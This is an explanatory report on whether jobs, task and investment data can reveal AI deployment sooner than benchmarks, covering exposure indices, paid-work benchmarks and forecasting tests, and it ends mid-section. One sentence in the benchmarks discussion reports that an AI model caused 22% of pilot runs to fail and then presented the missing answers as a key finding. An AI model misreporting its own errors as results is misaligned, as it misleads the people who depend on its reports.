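# Employment, Task and Investment Data as Early Indicators of AI Deployment

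## Capability, adoption, deployment and job effects: the terms and the data

Economists and forecasters use employment, task and investment data to judge how far artificial intelligence (AI) has entered ordinary work. Employment data count jobs, vacancies and hires. Task data record which tasks people do, or could do, with AI. Investment data track what firms spend on AI and on the data centres and chips behind it. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, measure performance on set problems, and a model can score very well on them while few workplaces use it. Forecasters would like to find leading indicators of workplace use, meaning data series that change before the level of use does.

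Arguments about AI and work often conflate what AI can do, how much people use it, and what that use does to jobs. Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions. Adoption is whether a firm or worker uses AI at all, under a stated definition of use. Deployment is how much real work people do with AI or hand over to it. A law firm where one partner drafts a monthly letter with a chatbot and a firm that runs every contract through one have both adopted AI, but the second deploys it much more. Diffusion is the spread of adoption and deployment over time, across firms, occupations and countries. Displacement is a fall in demand for human labour in a job or task because AI does the work.

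A stated definition matters because researchers have no agreed way to measure adoption, as an analysis from the think tank Brookings points out, and the published figures differ widely. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, lists several for the United States. The Census Bureau finds that about 20% of firms use AI. In a household survey, over 40% of employed people report using it at work. Ramp, an expense-management company, finds that more than half of its clients pay for it. These figures can all be right because they cover different groups and count them differently. The Census figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size, although large firms adopt more, and Ramp's clients lean towards technology. A forecast that "half of firms will have adopted AI by 2028" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names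 the survey.

### From a model release to a headcount

The release of a model can affect the number of people in work through several steps: first use, intensive use, reorganised tasks, changed hiring and finally changed headcount. Firms don't always follow this order, but the simplification is useful because different data measure different steps and progress can stall at any step.

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, list limited access, the cost of integrating AI with existing systems, and low demand as reasons a new model may go unused. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a rough sense of the gap between capability and use. It compares human ratings of which tasks AI could speed up with records of what people did with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Of 872 US occupations, 93% contained at least one task that AI could speed up, and 64% contained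 at least one that matched recorded Claude use. Because a single matching task is enough to count an occupation, the share is much lower when counted by task, at about 13% of the list (2,347 of 17,925 entries). That is probably too low for AI as a whole, since the records leave out every rival product.

Firms that adopt AI may also never move beyond limited use. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives and found adoption "widespread but shallow at most firms", mostly through subscriptions. SIEPR similarly finds that most adopters use AI in only one or two business functions, or only occasionally across more of them. A subscription is cheap and easy to cancel, but using AI in a process where mistakes cost money requires access to the firm's data, a way to check the output, and a person responsible for it.

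Workers may use AI heavily without their firm changing how it organises work. If an analyst finishes a report in half the time but the report then waits a week for a manager's signature, the firm gains almost nothing until it changes the approval process. Firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but measurable economic returns appeared only in the late 1990s, after firms had also spent money on business software, retraining and restructuring. Measured productivity can fall at first, because firms divert people and money to the reorganisation.

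Reorganised work does not lead straight to changed hiring either. A large Danish study summarised by SIEPR found that AI adoption changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected employment, hours or earnings. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, suggest that firms may hold on to their staff while they work out what AI is good for, because hiring is troublesome and the technology uncertain. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, argue that because dismissing and replacing workers is costly, an employer may first change whom it recruits or what it asks recruits to do. They offer this as motivation and do not test it, and their evidence from 752.6 million Chinese job ads only partly fits the chain from reorganised work to changed hiring. The mix of tasks stayed flat within the occupations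 that employers kept advertising, and most of the change came from which occupations they advertised, so hiring shifted with little sign in the ads that tasks had been reorganised. Chen and colleagues add that the business cycle could explain the pattern as well as AI could.

The last step, from hiring to headcount, depends on how fast people leave. A firm of 1,000 that loses 100 people in a year and replaces half of them shrinks by 5% without layoffs. Where few people quit, a hiring freeze takes much longer to reduce headcount.

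Headcount can also change when the earlier steps have barely happened. According to SIEPR, some companies that cite AI for layoffs appear to be freeing up cash for AI investment or reversing over-hiring from the pandemic. Executives have a motive to cite AI, since it is a more flattering explanation for layoffs than a hiring mistake.

### Why the effect on employment can have either sign

Economists who study automation usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for example, records receipts, closes the monthly books and advises the business owner on tax. AI might take over recording receipts, speed up the monthly close, and create a new task, such as checking the software's entries.

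Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, built a formal model on this idea. They place tasks on a scale of length one that ends at a point N, with the tasks that most favour people at the top. Capital, which includes software, does every task up to a point I, and workers do the rest. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share of the value produced is N − I. Better automation raises I and so cuts labour's share (the displacement effect), while new tasks for people raise N and so increase it (the reinstatement effect). Automation also makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms want more labour for the tasks that machines do not do (the productivity effect). The total wage bill equals value added multiplied by labour's share. Automation pushes the share down and value added up, so the wage bill can rise or fall. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse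 for workers than excellent automation, because a machine only slightly better than the cheap labour it replaces displaces just as many people but brings little growth.

The effect of AI on jobs depends heavily on how customers respond to a lower price. Suppose a team of ten people makes 100 units a week, with wages as the only cost. AI raises output per worker by 25%, from 10 units to 12.5, so the same 100 units need only eight people and the cost per unit falls by 20%. If competition lowers the price by the same 20%, the team needs 8.8 people when demand responds weakly and customers buy 110 units, or 11.2 when it responds strongly and they buy 140. At 125 units, the team still needs ten people, and customers spend the same total as before.

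Economists call this responsiveness the price elasticity of demand, and the break-even point is an elasticity of one. Bessen (2018) used the idea to explain the long history of US textiles, steel and cars. According to the summary on the site Empirical Economics of AI, employment in such industries follows an inverted U, with automation adding jobs while elasticity is above one and removing them once it drops below.

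The ten-person team has the same capability and deployment in both cases, and only the buyers differ. Growing headcount at a heavy user of AI is therefore poor evidence that the AI does little. The growth may also come at the expense of rivals, so that employment rises at the firm but falls in the industry. Common measures of how far AI could affect each occupation omit these effects. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) acknowledges that its own measures do not account for how demand responds when AI lowers prices.

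### Occupation codes and O\*NET

To connect AI with jobs, researchers need a common list of occupations. US federal agencies use the Standard Occupational Classification, which has 867 detailed occupations, each with a six-digit code. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* gives the example of 19-1011, the code for animal scientists. The first two digits stand for life, physical and social science, the third for life scientists, the fourth and fifth for agricultural and food scientists, and the sixth for animal scientists specifically. Agencies assign codes based on the work performed rather than the job title, so a "coronary care unit staff nurse" counts as a registered nurse.

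The current list of occupations dates from 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision* schedules the next one to be settled in 2027 and used from 2028. Until then, any new occupation that AI creates has no code of its own, and its workers are counted under an older heading or in an "all other" category. Occupational statistics are therefore more likely to show old jobs shrinking than new ones appearing.

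O\*NET is the US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and activities. Mouchel and colleagues count 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in the February 2026 version. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's impact on work and found that 16 used O\*NET data in some way. They caution that doing a job well may involve more than the sum of its tasks, and they expect AI to have less effect on the parts that task lists don't cover.

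The task descriptions go out of date. O\*NET staff gather much of the data by surveying workers and occupational experts, and the schedule on O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* page lists between 78 and 101 occupations a year from 2022 to 2025. At that pace, covering every occupation takes about a decade. The August 2026 release was larger, and O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports new task ratings for 205 occupations and newly emerging tasks for 49. However, a new rating can update the estimate of how often workers do a task without updating the task's description. A separate O\*NET tally lists all 923 occupations as updated every year since 2022, but it counts a change to any category of data as an update.

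Chen and colleagues note that the task list for computer programmers changed little between the 2015 and 2026 releases, although programmers' work changed repeatedly over that period. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compared the 2018 and 2022 versions and found identical task lists for about 54% of the occupations it could match. An identical list may mean that the work didn't change or that nobody re-surveyed the occupation. If nobody re-surveyed it, a score based on the list rates today's AI against an old description of the job.

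### The kinds of data

Six kinds of data recur in research on AI and work:

- An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up.
- Usage logs are records of what people do with a particular AI product, which researchers match to O\*NET's tasks or activities.
- Job postings are the vacancies that employers advertise, with the duties and requirements they choose to mention.
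- Payroll records count the people whom firms actually pay, often monthly and by occupation and age.
- Spending records capture what firms pay to AI vendors.
- Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres, chips and robots, as opposed to running costs such as subscriptions.

Exposure scores relate to capability, the first stage of the chain. Usage logs and spending records give evidence of first use and intensity of use, job postings of hiring, and payrolls of headcount. Capital spending by the companies that build AI comes before most of this, because they build data centres for use they expect. None of these six kinds of data captures the middle stage, the reorganisation of tasks, well. The text of job ads comes closest and is more current than O\*NET, but Putka and colleagues warn that ads follow no common quality standard and serve partly as marketing.

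### Comparing groups over time

Suppose employment in some occupation falls after a new model comes out. The model may be to blame, or the whole economy may have slowed. Difference-in-differences is the standard way to separate the two. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group over the same period. With invented numbers:

| | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|
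| Occupations exposed to AI | 1,000 | 970 |
| Comparison occupations | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The exposed group lost 30 jobs and the comparison group gained 10, so the estimated effect is a loss of 40 jobs. This estimate is correct only if the exposed group would also have gained 10 jobs without AI.

Unemployment among the fifth of US workers most exposed to AI has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022, while SIEPR reports a rise of 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth over the same period. Unemployment therefore rose 0.08 points less in the most exposed group, whereas displacement by AI would tend to make it rise more. Without the comparison, the 0.77-point rise could be mistaken for displacement.

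A pre-trend is a change in the gap between the groups that began before the event. Suppose that before the model came out, the exposed occupations had gone from 1,030 jobs to 1,000, and the comparison group from 990 to 1,000. The gap had already moved by 40, so the apparent effect of AI is just the earlier trend continuing. Something like this may have happened in the United States. According to two papers that SIEPR cites, hiring in exposed occupations began to weaken after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 and before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The dispute over falling employment among young workers in those occupations is partly about this timing.

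Parallel trends beforehand make it more plausible that AI caused a later gap between exposed and comparison occupations, but they do not prove it. Another shock can hit the exposed occupations at the same time as AI. Brookings notes that these occupations may also differ from the rest in pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work and the effects of tariffs. Workers who lose exposed jobs may move into the comparison occupations, which raises employment there and makes the effect of AI look larger than it was. Errors in the exposure scores tend to make the effect look smaller, because they put some affected occupations in the comparison group.

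## Can employment data show AI deployment sooner than benchmarks?

Employment data will rarely show deployment sooner than benchmarks. Benchmark scores for a new model can appear on the day of its release, while staffing changes only after firms have bought the model, put it to work and revised their hiring plans. The better argument for employment data is that they are a more valid measure of deployment, because they reflect what firms actually do. However, AI is only one of many things that affect them.

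### What counts as a leading indicator

A data series can lead one target and lag another. Job postings for paralegals, for example, may fall before the number of paralegals does but after law firms have started to use AI, so postings would lead headcount and lag deployment. A forecaster therefore has to name the target first, ideally with a source and a date, such as the share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau in December 2027 that they use AI.

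Once there is a target, the lead time should be reasonably stable. If postings fell three months before headcount in one episode and fourteen months before it in another, a new fall in postings gives little idea of when headcount will follow.

A good indicator also raises few false alarms, which is hard to achieve for AI. In US payroll records, employment in exposed occupations weakened soon after ChatGPT came out. But the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of statistical controls, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that the earlier ones probably had other causes. Anyone who blamed AI for the 2023 figures would probably have been wrong, even though the figures were accurate and prompt.

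The most practical test is whether the indicator improves forecasts of data not used to fit the model. The forecaster fits one model with the indicator and one without it, using data up to a certain month, and predicts the months that follow. The forecaster then moves the cutoff forward a month and repeats the comparison. If adding the indicator lowers the average squared error from 4 to 3, the improvement is 25%. The test should use the figures as first published, because a forecaster at the time could not have known the later revisions.

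Granger causality is a related test of whether past values of one series improve the prediction of another. With a single lag, it compares two equations:

- Without the indicator: Yₜ = a + b·Yₜ₋₁ + error
- With the indicator: Yₜ = a + b·Yₜ₋₁ + c·Xₜ₋₁ + error

Here Y is the target, such as this month's job postings, and X is the candidate indicator. If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, X "Granger-causes" Y. With several lags, each has its own c, and the test is whether all of them are zero. Despite the name, the test shows only whether X helps predict Y, so a decent weather forecast Granger-causes rain.

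### A test on online discussion of AI

Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?*, applied both the Granger test and the forecasting test to a candidate indicator, how much people discussed language models in Reddit posts and news articles. They sorted this discussion by the occupation of the people using the models, then checked whether it preceded changes in thirteen groups of occupations between June 2022 and June 2024.

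They tracked four outcomes. One was Indeed's index of job postings. The other three came from about four million LinkedIn profiles: net hiring (people starting in an occupation minus people leaving it, divided by the number working in it), how long people stayed in new jobs, and how long they went without work between jobs.

Discussion predicted changes one to seven months ahead, depending on the occupation and the outcome. The results were clearest for net hiring, where Reddit activity mostly preceded changes by one to three months in groups such as business, management and computing. Reddit activity preceded changes in job postings by about one month in healthcare, five in computing and seven in the arts. In the forecasting test, which trained each model on ten months of data, Reddit data improved one-month forecasts of postings in eight of the thirteen groups. News was more useful for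 three-month forecasts, mainly in computing, healthcare, law and the life sciences.

Cao and colleagues call online discussion a reliable leading indicator, which seems too strong. The data cover only 25 months, and a model with seven lags of each series has fifteen coefficients to estimate. Thirteen occupations, four outcomes, two sources and seven lags make 728 possible combinations. If discussion had no predictive value, about 36 of these would still be significant at the 5% level and about seven at the 1% level. The lead times don't look stable. For job postings in education, the paper gives a lead of about seven months in one passage and within one month in another.

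The period is also awkward because its only surge of interest in AI coincided with a long fall in job postings after interest rates rose. Cao and colleagues started in June 2022 to avoid the sharpest break in the postings data, but two series that trend in opposite directions for two years can look related when they are not. A second rise in AI discussion, while the economy was growing, would be much more informative.

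Even if the results hold up, they don't support using employment data as an early signal, because the study uses other data to predict employment.

### Three benchmarks built from paid work

Critics used to complain that benchmarks resembled exams. Three newer benchmarks use tasks that people are paid to do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the three.

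| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index (RLI) | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 freelance projects | 480, from investment banking, consulting and corporate law |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts devised them | Freelancers had completed them for clients | Professionals devised them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
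| Grading | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's | An AI model checks the work against a rubric |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

A typical GDPval task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. One RLI project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, is to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations. In APEX-Agents, the AI might have to decide whether leaked data count as personal data under European privacy law, using a folder that also holds another client's files.

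The average RLI project length of 29 hours is a little misleading because a few very long projects raise it. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. All the projects together are worth more than $140,000 and cover 23 kinds of freelance work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page.

The February scores are now out of date, at least for RLI. When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark, the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). Some of the rise up to mid-2026 came from better test conditions.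 The testers now allow up to 24 hours per project, supply more than 30 professional applications and add a second AI agent that criticises the first one's work.

GDPval has less room left to rise. Its 74% means that judges preferred the AI's work in 60% of cases and called a tie in 14%. A third-party version, GDPval-AA, compares models with one another rather than with professionals, so it cannot yield an equivalent percentage. Opus 5.5 still ranks above Fable 5.2 on that version (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Two models can therefore rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks that are both meant to represent paid work.

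Benchmarks also face a tradeoff between speed and validity. Human grading is slow and expensive, so RLI built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge passed far too many projects from newer models. For GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9%, while human judges passed 6.25%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so a forecaster could use such a judge to compare models, but not to estimate how much freelance work AI can do.

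### The argument for employment data

The argument for preferring employment data has three premises: benchmarks test self-contained tasks, deployment also depends on reliability, integration, price and demand, and firms adjust their staffing when they deploy AI. The conclusion is that staffing data track deployment better than benchmarks do.

Benchmarks mostly test self-contained tasks. In GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, the AI receives one fixed set of instructions and returns one finished product, whereas an employee can ask what the client meant. GDPval and RLI also supply only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents includes duplicates and half-finished projects in its folders, but it too leaves out the company policies and strategy that an employee would have to keep in mind. Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores would point to people delegating more tasks to AI, not to the automation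 of whole jobs.

Freelance work is a partial exception, because freelancers often get little more than a short brief and a few files. RLI may therefore be a fairly good guide to what work clients on a freelance site could hand to AI, but a worse guide to what work employers could.

Benchmarks do not have to be self-contained, however. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's recurring work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but staff would have rejected or revised the output on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under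 test.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, found that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees at a small research organisation. Fable 5.2 was one of the six, even though it can complete two in five freelance projects.

The claim that deployment depends on more than capability is the strongest part of the argument. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains that even a well-made public benchmark can misstate a system's value to a particular firm, because AI performance is uneven across tasks and the firm's mix of tasks can differ from the benchmark's.

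Suppose an AI system makes mistakes on 2% of routine invoices and 30% of disputed ones. On a benchmark where 80% of the invoices are routine, its error rate is 7.6%. At a firm that buys the system mainly to handle disputes, where 70% of the invoices are disputed, its error rate is 21.6%. At a firm where 95% of the invoices are routine, it is 3.4%, so the benchmark overstates the error rate for that firm. In Gans's model, losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when a firm's most common tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

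Gans proposes that AI providers publish benchmark results by category of task, so that each firm can apply its own weights. This would also help forecasters if they knew how common each task was across the economy. But the proposal is a way to improve benchmarks, and it gives no reason to think that headcounts are a better measure.

Price is also a reason a capability may go unused. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that on a test of whether code is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting and $44.70 at "max". The "max" setting scored lower than the one just below it. A benchmark table that lists only the best score may not show whether anyone would pay for that performance.

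Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They consider it a mistake to select GDPval's fields by share of GDP, since AI's impact is so uneven, and offer a benchmark of high-value fields instead. Their choice makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but GDPval's breadth is an advantage for forecasting deployment across the whole economy.

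The weakest premise is that staffing responds to deployment. The best recent evidence for it is *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026), which combines 34.8 million US job postings with usage records from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to more than 400 AI models. The records cover about two quadrillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process), roughly 2% of world consumption. More than half of these tokens came from AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own.

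The paper measures a listed firm's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moves with total weekly agent use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months, and 3.20% lower over nine. After the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, the six-month difference was 4.73%. The difference was concentrated in non-senior jobs.

This supports a link between AI and hiring, with two qualifications. First, exposure here is inferred from the stock market, so it may partly reflect investors' expectations as well as what firms have deployed, although Tsyvinski checks the measure against what firms say about AI in securities filings and earnings calls. Second, and more important for choosing an indicator, exposure to AI use in general has no statistically significant relation to later job postings once Tsyvinski accounts for agents.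 If that is right, a firm can deploy chatbots widely without visibly changing its job ads, and a forecaster who watches only job ads would miss the deployment.

Other evidence suggests that employment has responded little to AI overall so far. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78% of firms used AI but reported almost no net effect on employment over the previous three years. The Danish study described earlier is consistent with this. Gains at some firms may offset losses at others, and over 40% of the surveyed firms expect employment to rise or fall. But a forecaster who had used total headcount to estimate AI use would have wrongly concluded that there was hardly any.

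Even if staffing did respond to deployment, the conclusion would not follow. AI can raise or lower headcount, and other shocks affect it too, so forecasters cannot infer the amount of deployment from the size of a change in staffing. Employment data are the right evidence for forecasting jobs, but records of use and spending are more direct evidence for forecasting deployment.

Someone who prefers benchmarks could accept all of this and still argue that capability has to come first, because firms cannot hand over work that no model can do. Labour data may also lag by years, as returns on personal computers did. The Center for AI Safety similarly presents RLI as a way for policymakers to prepare. In a small example from Epoch AI, Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that the testers dropped the task from their evaluation, and the organisation now partly automates that step in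 its daily work.

This reply is right about the order of events but much less helpful about the time between them. At Epoch AI, the people who ran the test also did the work, so they could act on the result at once. A bank that has to connect a model to its records and satisfy its regulators may take years. No one has yet shown that a given rise in GDPval or RLI scores precedes a given rise in deployment by a stable number of months, and three to twelve months of RLI scores above the floor is too little data to show it. Benchmarks are therefore early, but they have not passed the other tests of a leading indicator.

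The interval also depends on how good the output must be before a task is worth handing to AI. If the output must need almost no correction, a rise from 40% to 65% of criteria met may have little effect on deployment, while a smaller rise later may have a large one.

### When each kind of data could reflect one release

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November 2026, is a convenient starting point. The dates below are the earliest at which each source could reflect the new model. Future dates are estimates based on the usual publication schedules.

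| Data | Earliest date | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 9 November 2026 | Capability |
| Weekly token counts | Mid-November 2026 | Use of the model on one service |
| Official US jobs report | 4 December 2026 | Total employment and unemployment |
| Census Bureau business survey | December 2026 | Share of firms using any AI |
| Vendor's usage report | When the vendor chooses to publish | Tasks people do with the vendor's models |
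| Payroll data by occupation and age | Mid-January 2027 | Headcount at one payroll company's clients |
| Annual surveys | 2028, for the whole of 2027 | Employment or AI use over a year |

The Census Bureau's survey is quick because it runs in two-week rounds, but it detects new models poorly. A firm that switches from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 counts as an AI user both before and after the switch. Only firms that start using AI because of the new model would raise the survey's measure of AI use.

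The payroll date is based on an expected delay equal to the summer's, when figures for June 2026 appeared on 12 August. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates these figures every month from the records of ADP, the largest US payroll company, and describes them as an early signal. They are early compared with other labour statistics that are as detailed by occupation.

All of these dates are too early for firms to have reacted. The official jobs report for November counts people on payrolls in the pay period that includes the 12th, three days after Fable 5.2 came out. If hiring responds over the six to nine months that Tsyvinski studied, the changes would build up until some time between May and August 2027, and payroll figures for those months would come out between about mid-July and mid-October. By then firms will have moved on to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini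 4 Neon also came out within weeks of Fable 5.2, so employment data could at best show the combined effect of a generation of models.

*High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (Berger, 2026) tracks three faster sources of labour data: unemployment insurance claims, Indeed's job postings and a weekly employment series from ADP. Using them shortens the wait for publication, which is a matter of weeks, but firms still take months to change their staffing.

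### Revisions and missing answers

Employment figures are often revised after they are first published. Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that US payroll employment fell by 6,000 in November 2026, and that the BLS cut its earlier estimates by 78,000, thirteen times the month's change. Unemployment also fell, to 4.03%, so the same jobs report could be used to argue that the job market was weakening or strengthening. Berger treats the payroll figure as ordinary monthly noise.

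Revisions happen mainly because some employers respond late and statisticians later align the survey with more complete tax records. Revisions of this size can easily hide an AI effect of a few thousand jobs a month. Averaging over several months reduces the noise but loses some of the speed that made monthly data attractive.

Some firms and households never answer, and response rates to the main US labour surveys have fallen over the past decade. Lower response rates make estimates less precise, and also biased if those who stop answering differ from those who continue. Suppose that 200 firms in a sample of 1,000 use AI. If 60% of the non-users respond but only 40% of the users, the survey receives answers from 480 non-users and 80 users, and measured adoption is about 14% when the true figure is 20%. If the users' response rate fell from 60% to 40% between two rounds, measured adoption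 would fall by almost six percentage points even if no firm had stopped using AI.

Payroll records avoid this problem because firms have to pay their staff whether or not they answer surveys. But these records also have gaps. The Stanford sample includes only firms with five years of ADP history, about 25,000 when the series began, so it leaves out a start-up that uses AI from its first day and never hires a support team.

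## Exposure indices: scoring occupations by what AI could do

To look for an effect of AI in employment data, researchers first have to decide which occupations AI could affect. Most use an exposure index, which scores every occupation on its exposure to AI. Forecasters like these scores because researchers can produce them before anyone has adopted the technology. However, the scores depend on judgements about what AI can do, and different methods of judging this give very different results.

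### Four ways to build an index

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored whole occupations in *The Future of Employment*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from O\*NET's ratings of traits they considered hard for machines, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation, and those above 70% employed 47% of US workers.

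Michael Webb (2020) used patents instead. He took verb-noun pairs such as "diagnose disease" from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O\*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scores highly if many patents describe what its workers do. This method doesn't require anyone to judge what AI can do, but a patent shows only that an inventor wanted to automate something, not that the invention works.

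Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2021) based their index on human abilities. They chose ten applications in which AI had made progress, including image recognition and translation, and asked online workers how closely each one related to 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and stamina. An occupation's AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score is the average exposure of these abilities, weighted by how much the occupation needs each one. Each ability's exposure is the same in every occupation, so written comprehension counts as equally exposed in a judge's job and a proofreader's.

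Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, built the index that most recent research uses. They asked whether a large language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the result, and gave each task one of three ratings:

- E0 (no exposure): the model saves too little time, or makes the result worse.
- E1 (direct exposure): a chatbot alone could halve the time.
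- E2 (exposure with added software): a chatbot alone could not, but software built on top of the model could.

Annotators marked tasks that depend on image capabilities separately, as E3, but Eloundou and colleagues merged these with E2 in their analysis. They then summarised each occupation in three ways. The lower bound, α, is the share of tasks rated E1. The upper bound, ζ, is the share rated E1 or E2. The measure they prefer lies halfway between the two:

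β = (share of tasks rated E1) + 0.5 × (share of tasks rated E2)

E2 tasks get half weight because they require further investment. Human annotators rated O\*NET's 2,087 broad work activities and some of its tasks, while an early version of GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks. Measured by β, about 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would adopt the technology, and their ratings do not separate tasks that AI would help with from tasks it would take over.

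### A worked example

Take an invented occupation, an administrator at a small lettings agency, with ten tasks of equal weight.

| Rating | Tasks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Write property adverts; draft letters to tenants; summarise inspection reports | 3 |
| E2 | Chase overdue rent; book repairs; check references; answer tenants' questions about their accounts | 4 |
| E0 | Show flats; hand over keys; inspect flats for damage | 3 |

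A chatbot can draft a letter from a short instruction, but it needs access to the agency's accounts to chase overdue rent. Here α is 0.3, ζ is 0.7, and β is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

If the weight on E2 is w instead of one half, the administrator's score is 0.3 + 0.4w. For comparison, the table includes an invented museum curator with four E1 tasks, one E2 task and five E0 tasks.

| Weight on E2 | Administrator | Curator |
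|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.425 |
| 0.5 (β) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The administrator becomes more exposed than the curator when the weight rises above one third, so the weight can change the order of occupations as well as their scores.

An occupation's score also depends on how its tasks are weighted. Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O\*NET calls "core" twice the weight of "supplemental" ones. If the three E0 tasks were supplemental and the other seven core, the administrator's β would rise from 0.50 to 0.59, even with every rating unchanged.

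If all ten tasks took equally long and AI exactly halved the time for each exposed task, the administrator would save 15% of the working week with a chatbot alone, and 35% once all the added software existed. A β of 0.5 therefore does not mean that AI could do half the job.

### Credit for software not yet built

The weight on E2 matters just as much in real data. With the human ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, 2.3% of occupations score above one half if E2 tasks count for nothing, 21.6% if they count half and 47.3% if they count fully.

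Mouchel and colleagues show how the weight affects comparisons between indices. In November 2026 they released a new index, for which seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) rated O\*NET's tasks. Each model received recent news and research about a task, split the task into steps, and based its rating on the step that takes up most of the time. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5. The 2023 column uses GPT-4's ratings, and the 2026 column uses the version of the new index not fitted to usage data.

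| Weight on E2 | 2023 index | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

Someone comparing the two columns could report that exposure had more than doubled since 2023, or that it had fallen by a third. GPT-4 classed 41.4% of tasks as needing added software or image capabilities, while the newer models classed only 12% to 24% that way. Six of the seven newer models also rated more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did. This may be partly because the 2026 instructions describe a more capable system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Some tasks that needed added software in 2023 therefore no longer do.

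Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle the choice of weight. That seems right if the index is meant to describe potential, but if it is meant to predict current use, data can at least narrow the choice. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) estimated the weight from British workers' reports of whether they use AI. They got about one third for their main rating model, though for six of their nine models the margin of error included one half. Changing the weight barely affected how well the index predicted use, so one half is a harmless convention for that purpose. The choice matters much more for headline figures on how many workers are exposed.

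The distinction between E1 and E2 also predicts current use poorly. Mouchel and colleagues took tasks that GPT-4 had rated E1 or E2 and compared those that people bring to Claude with those that they don't. Given one used and one unused task, choosing by the 2023 ratings identifies the used one about 54% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance.

### How far raters agree

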